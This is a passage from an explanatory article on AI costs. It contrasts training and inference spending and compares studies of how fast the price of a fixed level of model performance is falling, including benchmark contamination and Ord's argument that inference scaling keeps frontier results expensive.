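# Will frontier AI models keep getting cheaper to train and run, and what does the answer mean for safety planning?

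## What "cheaper AI" can mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The leading ones in 2026 are large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text and can hold a conversation, write software, or carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Making and running them takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and the expense affects who can build such a model, who can afford to use it and how many copies can run at once. Anyone planning for the dangers of AI therefore has reason to ask whether it will keep getting cheaper. The evidence looks contradictory at first, largely because people use the word "cost" for at least six different sums of money.

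### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer runs text and practice problems through the model repeatedly, and each pass adjusts the billions of numbers (parameters) that determine its output. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second completes about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ in a day, according to the investment firm BOND. By 2023, the largest models had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That machine would need more than three centuries to perform 10²⁵ operations, so developers split the work among thousands of chips.

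Inference is the running of a finished model, which takes new computation for every question. Developers measure it in tokens, units of text that are each roughly a short word or part of one. OpenAI's rule of thumb, which BOND repeats, is that 100 tokens make about 75 words. Business customers pay by the token, as the corporate-spending company Ramp explains in *The cost of AI is decreasing* (2025). They pay for the text they send, the text they receive and, with many recent models, the working that the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists prices of $12 per million output tokens for Terra, the company's mid-range model, and $1.20 for the smaller Luna. At Terra's rate, a 750-word reply costs a little over one cent.

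Tokens from different models differ in price partly because larger models use more chip capacity per token. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million AI agents (models working on their own through many steps) at once if the agents used frontier models, or almost 2 billion if they used cheap ones (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. If training costs $200 million, that comes to 20 cents per task over a billion tasks and 2 cents per task over ten billion. Inference, which means running the model, has to be paid for on every task. A task that needs $5 of computation will need it again the next time, and having more customers doesn't reduce that cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts this point at the centre of the debate. The difference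 between training and inference has become more important with inference scaling, which means getting better results by using more computation each time someone uses a model, because this adds to the cost that users cannot share.

### Six costs and a price

A handful of developers pay to train the best model of the day, and the cost has been rising. Published spending figures often combine this cost with others. For example, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that sum covers all the company's computing and infrastructure, not just the training of a single model.

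By contrast, the cost of training a model equal to an older one falls over time, because better methods require fewer FLOP and better chips make each one cheaper. In a conversation that Epoch AI published, one speaker said that a training run takes less time if the developer starts it later. A company can therefore match last year's best model for a small fraction of the original cost, while the company that built the original spends more than ever on its successor.

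Newspapers most often quote the price of a token, but how fast that price is falling depends on how it is measured. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked 21,024 posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026. Individual models' list prices fell by about 7% a year. The price for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, because new models kept arriving at prices close to those of the weaker models they overtook. The data did not establish any decline in the price of a completed task. They also leave out private discounts. What firms pay depends on which models they choose. American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, and Ramp's chief economist told Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, that the drop came partly from price cuts and partly from customers moving to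 simpler models.

Fixed-performance cost is the lowest cost, at a given date, of doing a fixed task or reaching a fixed score. It depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, so it can fall even when the price per token rises. On FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to answer roughly 27% of the problems in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI estimated that the cost fell roughly threefold, which implies that the price per token nearly tripled.

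Frontier cost is the cost of using the best model on the hardest tasks it can do, and those tasks change every year. An early example is OpenAI's o3, which attempted the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark in December 2024. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle at high effort, which is probably too low. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) noticed that the benchmark's organisers had raised their low-effort estimate from $20 to $200 per puzzle, and inferred that high effort had cost about $30,000 per puzzle.

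Finally, "cheaper AI" can mean a lower total bill for the customer, which also depends on how much the customer buys. Analysts at the consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token consumption grew by 450% (Rogelberg 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*). At half the price and 5.5 times the quantity, the bill is 2.75 times as large. Rogelberg also reports that Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months.

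The developer's cost of running a model is also different from what the buyer pays, whether that is measured by token price, task cost or total bill. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%, but didn't change the price of Sol, its top model. The company credited years of efficiency work. It said one improvement, a rewrite of low-level chip code, had helped lower the cost of serving the model by 20%. Other savings may account for the rest of Luna's price cut, or OpenAI may have accepted a thinner margin to win customers. The price list doesn't show which.

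### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer sells its best model to an insurance company, which uses it for two kinds of work. The first is checking a claim against a policy, which stays the same throughout. The second is the hardest programming the model can do. At the start, this is a small program that would take a programmer two hours. Two years later, it is a software project that would take a month. For simplicity, every token from a given model has the same price.

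| Quantity | At the start | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the best model | $200 million | $1.8 billion | 9 times as much |
| Training a model equal to the best one at the start | $200 million | $20 million | one tenth |
| A million tokens from the best model | $10 | $5 | half |
| Checking one claim | $2.00 | $0.04 | one fiftieth |
| The hardest programming task the best model can do | $30 | $2,000 | about 67 times as much |
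| The insurer's monthly bill | $23,000 | $82,000 | about 3.6 times as much |

At the start, the best model uses 200,000 tokens to check a claim, at $10 per million. Two years later, a small model does the same job with 100,000 tokens at 40 cents per million. The two-hour program uses 3 million tokens of the best model, and the month-long project uses 400 million. At the start, the insurer has 10,000 claims and 100 small programs a month. Two years later, it has 50,000 claims, which cost $2,000 in total, and 40 large projects, which cost $80,000.

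An economist who tracks the cost of handling a claim will report that AI has become fifty times cheaper in two years. The insurer's finance director, looking at the total bill, will report that it has become much more expensive, and so will the developer's accountants, looking at the cost of training. All three are right. The 67-fold rise in the cost of the hardest task compares a two-hour job with a month-long one, and no single task in the example has gone up in price. The small model can now write the old two-hour program for $1.20, and if the insurer had kept buying only what it bought at the start, its monthly bill would have dropped to $520. It pays more because it now buys work that no model could do before.

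A developer's prices can fall faster than its costs. Suppose the price of a million tokens from the best model fell from $10 to $5, while the cost of producing them fell from $6 to $4. The price halved, but the production cost fell by only a third, and the developer's margin shrank from $4 to $1. Someone who projected the price trend forward would overestimate the technical progress behind it. Without further savings, halving the price again would mean selling at a loss.

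Gundlach and colleagues point out that if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much inference, the better result costs ten times what the old one did. In their data, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold each year, while the cost of running the record-setting model on the benchmarks rose three- to eighteenfold.

### Why everyday chat is a poor guide

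Most people know AI through a chatbot, often a free one, and judge its cost by that experience. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* found in September 2025 that most conversations dealt with everyday tasks. A year later, practical advice made up 28.1% of requests, writing 21% and help with coding 4.6%, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). A question about a recipe or a cover letter needs a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and a mid-range model handles it well. OpenAI describes Terra as its model for everyday work and offers it in some products without a paid subscription.

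An agent on a long job uses far more tokens than a chat does. It makes a plan, calls other software, reads the output, checks the result and starts again when something fails. One industry source told TechNewsWorld that a single instruction can turn into hundreds of calls to the model and five to thirty times the tokens. The longest jobs use even more. The month-long project in the invented example takes as many tokens as 400,000 chat replies of 750 words. Scientific research and attacks on computer networks also involve many attempts, most of them failures, with a lot to read between attempts. Use is therefore uneven. In a typical company, the top 5% of users often consume more tokens than everyone else combined, according to early data cited by Bain.

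Long jobs also favour the best models, because small differences in reliability compound. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the work. It will finish a five-step job 95% of the time, but a 200-step job only 13% of the time. A model that is right 99.9% of the time will finish the 200-step job 82% of the time. The better model is therefore worth several times the price on the long job, though hardly worth paying extra for on the short one, where the two perform almost equally well. Real agents catch some of their own errors, so these figures exaggerate the gap.

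Not every agent needs the top model. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, scored Sol at 80 on its index of coding agents, Terra at 77 and Luna at 75. Terra cost about 60% less per task than Sol, and Luna about 80% less. A buyer therefore loses little by choosing a cheaper model for well-defined programming. The case for paying more is strongest when the work is long and unfamiliar and a nearly correct result is worthless. Much of what worries AI safety planners is work of this kind, so the price of a chat is weak evidence of what it would cost.

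Three views of where AI costs are heading are based on different evidence. Roodman (2026) represents the view that any given level of performance soon becomes cheap. In *The plunging price of thought*, he found that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell thirteenfold per year. Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the best performance stays expensive, since the dollar cost of the longest tasks agents can do may be growing even faster than the length of those tasks. Others distrust the prices themselves. Commenting on *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye's (2026) summary of Roodman's research, Nils H. Lehr objected that AI companies run at a loss and that part of the fall is a subsidy from their investors.

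## The view that a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper

People who expect AI to stay cheap accept that developers spend more every year on their best models. They claim that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls, so that within a couple of years a much cheaper model will do whatever the best model can do today. If they are right, a high price at the frontier is temporary, and planners should ask how long a new capability will stay expensive. The evidence for a steep fall is strong, but the best-known figure, thirteenfold a year, tracks only the cheapest way to pass a test.

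### The cheapest way to reach a score

Roodman and a colleague named Emberson measured the cost of a given level of performance by comparing how much it costs to reach the same score with different models. *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* ("When thinking starts to get as cheap as electricity", 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes the method. A model can use more or less computation on a question, and using more may raise its score, so each model has a curve relating cost to performance. Overlaying the curves of many models shows the lowest cost of reaching any score on any date.

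Suppose that in January two models score 70% on a test, one at 20 cents a question and the other at 12 cents. The price of a 70% score is then 12 cents a question. If a new model reaches 70% for 3 cents a question in June, that price has fallen fourfold, even if the older models cost the same as before.

The study covered five benchmarks in mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. On average, the cost of a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year. Roodman and Bye report declines of 39–43% a quarter for games (7- to 10-fold a year) and 50–52% for mathematics (16- to 19-fold). The detailed data go back about three years, and coarser evidence suggests a similar pace since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

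No other technology they compared has matched this pace. They put it at four times that of DNA sequencing, 18 times that of lithium batteries and 54 times that of electricity in the century up to 1973. These multiples make sense only on a logarithmic scale, where they imply that battery prices fell by about 13% a year and electricity prices by just under 5%.

Commentators most often cite an example from GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop. This drop was much larger than is typical. At the study's average rate, the cost would fall about 47-fold in 18 months, to around $0.006 a question. Treating the GPQA example as the norm would mean assuming that costs fall more than 80-fold a year.

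The economist Tabarrok (2026) used the same example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* to argue that models are getting "smarter and cheaper" together. Tabarrok concluded that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, threaten the leading developers less than people think, because the developers' own products keep getting cheaper too. That is plausible for Luna, but it fits the market of November 2025 less well. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models then offered most of the best deals on GPQA Diamond at low and middling prices, while closed models led mainly at the highest scores.

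### Older levels of performance fall more slowly

The thirteenfold figure is an average over performance levels of different ages, and the cost of a level falls more slowly as the level ages. When a model first reaches a level, the cost falls by 66% a quarter. Two years later it is falling by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye describe this as half as fast, which is true of the quarterly percentages, but the yearly factors are much further apart. After a year, a 66% quarterly decline leaves about 1.3% of the original price, a 75-fold fall, while a 32% quarterly decline leaves about 21%, a 4.7-fold fall.

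As a rough illustration, take a result that costs $10,000 when a model first achieves it. If the decline slows evenly (on a logarithmic scale) from the first rate to the second over two years, the price falls about 37-fold in the first year, to about $270, and 9-fold in the next, to $29. If it then falls 4.7-fold a year, it reaches $6 at the end of the third year, compared with 2 cents if the initial rate had continued throughout.

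This correction does little to weaken the hopeful view. For most purposes, it hardly matters whether something that cost $10,000 three years ago now costs $6 or 2 cents. The slowdown matters more for capabilities that are already cheap, because a buyer who plans to run a task a million times cares about every further halving of the price.

Roodman and Bye suggest that the early drop may reflect competition as well as better technology. A company that reaches a new level of performance before its rivals can charge a premium, but both forces then quickly bring the price down. If so, part of the early drop is a shrinking profit margin, and the developer's cost of running the model fell by less than the price. The steep early phase would also depend on rivals catching up quickly. A company that kept its lead for two years would have little reason to cut the price of its best model 350-fold, however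 far its running costs had fallen.

### Other estimates of the same decline

Gundlach and colleagues found a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens a model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They then fitted a line relating that cost to the model's score and the date, to estimate how much the cost fell each year for models with the same score. Their main estimate leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and performance. With those models included, the decline was a little over half as fast, perhaps because their developers were aiming at something else, such as speed.

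They also found that prices fell faster for better models. Models in the highest band of GPQA scores became 31 times cheaper each year, and those in the lowest band only 1.7 times. This agrees with the slowdown in the Epoch AI data, since models generally reached low scores first and companies have had the longest time to make that performance cheap. The estimates for programming are much less certain than those for science questions, because they had only 21 prices covering 19 models for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 138 prices covering 93 models for GPQA Diamond.

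Their range is close to Epoch AI's average, since a tenfold fall and a thirteenfold one differ little on a logarithmic scale. The data for *The Price of Progress* run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover different tests from Epoch AI's. The rate of decline also varies widely between tests, which an average doesn't show. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

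Older estimates were sometimes much higher. Epoch AI's first large study of the question, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025), found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. In March 2023, that score required GPT-4, at $37.50 per million tokens. By March 2024, Claude 3 Haiku could match it for 50 cents, and by December, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model could do so for 12 cents.

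The 900-fold figure is the steepest decline in Epoch AI's table, for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and it rests on only four models, released between May and December 2024. The token price fell about 62-fold in those seven months, from $7.50 to 12 cents. Epoch AI gets roughly 900-fold only by extending the fitted trend to a full year. It warned at the time that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

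These prices were also per token, not per answer. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their own rates are lower. They also left out the earliest years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually quickly, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

### Following the same product or the same quality

Zhu's price index is the hardest test of the hopeful view. It measures how prices changed across the market, including those of models that nobody would pick as the cheapest way to pass a test. The result depends on how the index deals with quality, which is easiest to see in a small invented market based on one of Zhu's illustrations.

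| Date | New model | Capability | Price per million tokens | Price per point of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 1 point | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| July | B | 2 points | $9.50 | $4.75 |
| Next January | C | 4 points | $9.00 | $2.25 |

After its release, each model gets 1% cheaper every six months. A matched-model index compares a model's current price with its price in an earlier month. A new model can't enter the index until it has two prices to compare, so the arrival of B and C has no effect, and the index for this market falls by only about 2% over the year. A quality-adjusted index measures the price of a given amount of capability, which has fallen by more than three quarters. Both calculations are correct, but a buyer who can switch models benefits from the larger fall.

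Official statistics can miss that kind of improvement. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models when it prices software for the consumer price index and makes no statistical adjustment for quality.

The real calculation can't simply divide price by points, because no natural unit of capability exists. Zhu combined 4,605 scores into one capability number for each model and fitted an equation:

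log(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

Here β is the extra price of a more capable model, and α is a constant. The month term δ measures how the price of the same capability changes over time. Zhu refitted the equation over a moving 13-month window because the premium for capability was shrinking.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, and the quality-adjusted index fell by 0.51, which is the 40% annual decline described earlier. The 95% confidence interval for the quality-adjusted decline runs from 0.11 to 0.89, or from 10% to 59% a year. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but better models lowered the quality-adjusted index by 0.58, for a net fall of 0.51.

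This decline came in jumps. Half of it came in February and September 2025, both times because of new models. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data in February, and small versions of GPT-5 in September. From January to July 2026 the index was flat. Its monthly changes add up to a rise of 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% on July 30, probably too late to affect these figures. Seven months without a fall are a reason to be careful about extending the rapid declines of 2025, but they don't prove that the trend has ended, especially since a few releases can move the index so far.

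Zhu first reported a faster fall, of 0.73 a year, using data that ran to August 2026. The August prices came from live web pages, all earlier prices came from archived copies, and most of the product listings changed between July and August. Among the 203 models with prices in both months, the median price change was zero. Zhu concluded that the change of source had caused the apparent drop, and ended the main series in July.

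### When test questions leak into training data

All these studies use benchmark scores to measure what a model can do. The scores are unreliable if a model's training data included the test questions, or close copies of them, because the model can then do well by recalling answers. This problem, called benchmark contamination, can make the price of a given level of performance seem to fall faster than it really did, because a newer, cheaper model has had more opportunity to learn the test than the older model it appears to match.

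Zhu looked for signs of leaked questions in the ten benchmarks that connect older models with newer ones on the capability scale. A sound benchmark should give similar scores to two models of equal overall ability, whichever year they came out. Six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could test behaved differently for different generations of models. Leaked questions would produce that pattern, but so could other differences between the generations.

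Removing the six suspect benchmarks barely changed the order of the models but changed the price index much more. The rank correlation between the old and new capability scales was 0.998, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The yearly fall in the price index went from 0.51 to 0.34 on Zhu's main method. On two other methods of handling errors in the capability estimates, it went from 0.75 to 0.35 and from 0.89 to 0.38. Without the six benchmarks, the results from two of the three methods were consistent with no fall in prices.

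The index can change even when the ranking doesn't, because the index depends on the size of the gaps between models. In the invented market, suppose leaked questions had given model C 4 points instead of 3. Correcting the score leaves the ranking the same, but the price per point becomes $3.00 rather than $2.25, and the year's fall becomes 70% rather than 78%. In Zhu's data, removing the suspect tests cut the estimated premium for capability by about half on one of the methods, so a more capable model released at the old price counted as a smaller price cut.

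Zhu's audit shows that checking whether benchmarks rank models correctly is not enough, but it can't be used to correct Epoch AI's thirteenfold estimate, because Roodman didn't use Zhu's capability scale and the two studies follow different prices. Gundlach and colleagues also fit prices against scores, so their estimate could have a similar error. Estimates based on fixed scores have a simpler problem. If a cheap model reached 75% partly by recall, it isn't a true substitute for the expensive model that reached 75% first.

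### The cost of a finished task

A per-token index misses changes in how many tokens a task takes, so Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task. One series rose by 0.31 a year in logs, another by 0.79, and a third, covering only March to July 2026, fell by 0.48. All three had wide intervals that included no change. Zhu therefore withdrew a per-task result from the first version of the paper and concluded that the data don't establish a quality-adjusted decline, though they don't establish flat or rising prices either.

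The main problem is that the available token counts all date from July or August 2026. Artificial Analysis measured how many tokens each model used on a fixed set of tasks. Zhu had to apply these counts to every earlier month, and two thirds of the observations use a count from a later date. If a model began using fewer tokens after its release, these figures couldn't show it.

For the same reason, among others, Zhu says the per-task series can't test Epoch AI's result. They leave out most of the models responsible for the price decline and include only 14 of the 87 that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a score in Epoch AI's data over that period. Those 14 account for an even smaller share of the monthly prices, 54 of 578.

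*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, gives a much more optimistic estimate. In August 2026 the consultancy used Artificial Analysis data on measured costs per task to estimate that a fixed level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. As a company's blog post, it deserves less weight than the longer studies. It also tracks the price of each capability level, which can fall quickly while a broader measure across the market hardly moves.

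### The cheapest model and the rest of the market

Suppose ten models can each do a certain job for $5, and then an eleventh becomes available that does it for 50 cents. The lowest price falls tenfold, but the average falls only to $4.59. Roodman measured something like the fall in the lowest price. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) points out that this analysis does not measure an average price. The lowest price is the right one for a buyer who needs only that job done and can switch freely. A firm that has built its products around one of the other ten models may save nothing for some time.

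This difference explains only part of the gap between the studies. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability, which is closer to Epoch AI's approach. The log of that price still fell by only 0.46 to 0.84 a year. The table puts the main results on the same scale, where a tenfold fall means the price ends the year at one tenth of its starting level.

| Source | What the price is for | Period | Yearly fall |
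|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark on the best-value models, at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | A token from the cheapest model above a fixed capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6- to 2.3-fold |
| Zhu | A token at a given capability, across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
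| Zhu | A token from the same model as before | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |

Much of the remaining gap may come from token use. In the FrontierMath example above, the total cost fell threefold, but a per-token comparison would have shown a price increase. The GPQA example also depends on short answers. At Luna's reduced price of $1.20 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys at most about 330 tokens, or some 250 words, which leaves room for very little written reasoning. A per-token price does not reflect the savings from leaving that reasoning out.

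The age of the performance level probably matters too. Zhu's two levels were the median and the 75th percentile of the models on sale in January 2025, so many models had already passed them. Epoch AI's own data suggest that such levels should be past their fastest decline in price. But age alone can't explain why 1.6- to 2.3-fold is so far below the 4.7-fold rate that Roodman and Bye found after two years.

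Part of the gap may also come from counting every model equally, however few people use it. Zhu had 2025 usage records for 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. The quality-adjusted token price of this group fell about 7-fold over the year when every model counted equally, and about 21-fold when the most-used models counted for more. These rates are similar to those in the more optimistic studies. They cover only one marketplace and one year, and exclude the flat months of 2026, but they suggest that Zhu's main index may understate the improvement available to customers who shop around.

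### Why a test score may flatter a small model

Choosing the cheapest model that reaches a score favors models that do better on the test than their general ability warrants. Leaked questions, training aimed at that kind of question, or luck can all raise a model's score in this way. The more models researchers compare, the more likely it is that the cheapest one reached the score partly through such an advantage. This affects the expensive model that first reached the score less, because developers were probably not yet training small models to match it.

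Tests also leave out much of what makes a larger model worth paying for. A GPQA question is short, has a definite answer and comes with everything the model needs to know. A smaller model that matches a larger one on such questions may not match it on a long project, where small differences in reliability add up. Specialised tests can be especially misleading. When Zhu compared results on chess puzzles with the general capability scale, the rank correlation was only 0.098, so a cheap model's skill at chess is almost no guide to its other abilities.

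Even the strongest models can look better on benchmarks than at work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own staff's jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led its overall capability index. A reader commenting as Mira under Roodman and Bye's summary argued that the price of real work would fall more slowly than the price of a test score, because it includes retries, checking and a person to approve the result. This is a sensible expectation, but Mira gives no measurements to support it.

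Nobody has measured the size of these biases well, but a simple calculation gives some sense of how much they could matter. A price that falls thirteenfold a year for three years falls about 2,200-fold in total. If the cheap models at the end of that period were so overrated that a true equivalent cost ten times as much, the fall would still be 220-fold, or about sixfold a year. Contamination and narrow tests can therefore make the published rate far too high without overturning the claim that the same performance gets much cheaper. This reasoning works best for short, well-defined tasks like those in the benchmarks. There is no comparable price series for a month of unsupervised research, so nobody can calculate a rate for it.

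## The view that the best performance stays expensive to run

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, gave a reason in October 2025 to expect the best performance to stay expensive even as older levels get cheap, based on how developers now improve their models. The argument has four parts:

- Most recent gains have come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.
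- RL helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of longer chains of reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers.
- Longer reasoning takes more computation every time someone uses the model.
- A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but can't do the same with the cost of reasoning.

If this view is right, each further improvement at the frontier raises the cost of getting the best results, and progress slows once customers won't pay for more. Longer reasoning clearly costs more per use, but there is little public data on how much of the progress depends on it.

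### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Ord, the growth of pre-training stalled around 2024 and RL became the main source of improvement.

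OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. But GPT-4o scored 127 for general capability and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning after pre-training. The comparison can't show whether o3 gives better answers at the same length or does better only because it writes more before answering.

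Ord tried to separate these effects by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's test scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through them to estimate what it would score with only as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5. Any advantage over Sonnet 3.5 at that token count is a gain from RL at no extra running cost, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

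| Test | Gain at the same token use | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the further gain took up to 30 times as many tokens, so it cost up to 30 times as much per question. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the improvement to RL and half to longer reasoning. They measured the RL share by turning off Sonnet 3.7's reasoning mode. Ord pointed out that even with reasoning off, the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so part of the gain that seemed to add no running cost came from longer output.

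This comparison covers one pair of models from one company. The older model couldn't have gained 28 points just by writing 30 times as much, because its successor learned to use the extra length through RL. Attributing all 28 points to inference is therefore an accounting choice, but it is the right one for a question about cost, because users pay for the extra tokens whatever made them useful. On that basis, the claim that RL works largely through longer reasoning holds up for early reasoning models. Ord wanted to repeat the comparison across later generations, but outsiders can't separate the effect of more RL from everything else that changed between releases.

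### Reading OpenAI's charts

Ord also argues that RL is an inefficient way to use computation. The main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. One plots them against the computation o1 used to answer, the other against the computation OpenAI used for RL. Each chart covers roughly a hundredfold increase in computation.

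Both axes are logarithmic, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. The data lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same number of points to the score.

On the inference chart, the score climbs from about 20% to about 80% over two tenfold steps, or about 30 points per step. If a 20% score cost 10 cents a question, 50% would cost $1 and 80% would cost $10. The two steps look the same on the chart, but the first adds 90 cents a question and the second adds $9. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord warns that brute force can produce a similar picture, so a straight line on such a chart is little evidence that a model reasons efficiently.

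On the RL chart, the score rises only from about 33% to about 66%, which is roughly half the slope. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold steps. Matching the 60-point gain by RL alone would take four steps instead of two, and 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 is 10,000. In general:

multiple of computation needed = 10^(points to gain ÷ points per tenfold increase)

A 60-point gain takes 10² = 100 times the computation if each tenfold increase adds 30 points, and 10⁴ = 10,000 times if each adds 15.

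The slope is in the exponent, so small errors in reading the chart change the multiple a lot. A rise of 33 points gives 16.5 points per tenfold increase and a multiple of about 4,300. If the true rise were 40 points, the multiple would be 1,000, and if it were 27, the multiple would be about 28,000. But Ord checked the estimate against OpenAI's training curve for o3, where the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL. That is close to 15 points per tenfold increase, which makes the slope more credible for this kind of test.

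In a February 2026 reply for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain found the observation interesting but put little weight on the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had left the numbers off the horizontal axes and the slopes rest on a few points. Denain added that such trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

Denain also doubted that the slope would stay the same. In one study, the newer Scaled RL method gained more than twice as many points per tenfold increase in computation as the older GRPO on comparable benchmarks. If OpenAI had doubled its slope from 15 points to 30, the multiple in the formula would fall from 10,000 to 100, and RL would match inference. The study used far less computation than o1 or o3, so it doesn't show that any leading developer has achieved such an improvement. But OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL at first, when it was a small part of the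 training bill, and Denain thinks better and more varied practice tasks have probably improved the returns since.

The 10,000-fold figure therefore reasonably describes two early models on competition mathematics, but it is a poor basis for forecasting later models. Denain does agree with the weaker claim that when a model can solve a task at all with enough inference, adding inference often looks more efficient than adding RL.

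The poor returns mattered little at first because developers started with so little RL. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pre-training and $1 million on RL. Ten times as much RL raises the total from $101 million to $110 million. Another tenfold increase brings it to $200 million, half of it for RL, and the next brings it to $1.1 billion. Better methods would increase the performance gained from each tenfold increase, but they wouldn't change how quickly the total cost grows once RL costs as much as pre-training. In October 2025 Ord thought the leading developers were close to that point.

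### Why more customers don't reduce the cost

Ord writes that inference costs "can't be made up in volume". Suppose a developer could get the same improvement either by spending an extra $1.8 billion on training or by adding 90 cents of reasoning to each task. Longer reasoning would be cheaper for fewer than two billion tasks, and training would be cheaper for more. A developer with a very popular model would therefore choose training if it could, so Ord's conclusion depends heavily on whether training can still deliver the same improvement at a bearable price.

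The rule also applies per task, and one task can serve many customers. If a company spends $10,000 on reasoning to write a program and sells the program to a million people, the reasoning costs one cent per customer.

A developer can also use inference for training by running an expensive model at length on many problems, keeping the good answers, and training another model to produce them with less compute. Ord has described this kind of loop as a possible route to rapid self-improvement. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found the preconditions in place, since inference has become much cheaper and developers increasingly train small models on more data than is optimal for training alone. The data couldn't show whether any developer was running the loop. If one is, its current spending on inference partly funds a later, cheaper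 model. The claim that inference costs can't be spread would then hold for a particular model on a particular task but be too strong for the industry over several years.

A higher running cost also doesn't always mean worse value. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same work. If a task would take a person twice as long and the model uses twice as many tokens, the model has done a bigger job at the same rate. Progress of that kind could continue without making AI less competitive with human labour. The post illustrates the distinction with invented data, and presents only as a suspicion its view that most progress in 2025 was of that kind. Ord's estimates of what agents cost per hour of equivalent human work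 suggest otherwise, although others dispute the method.

### How long a capability stays expensive

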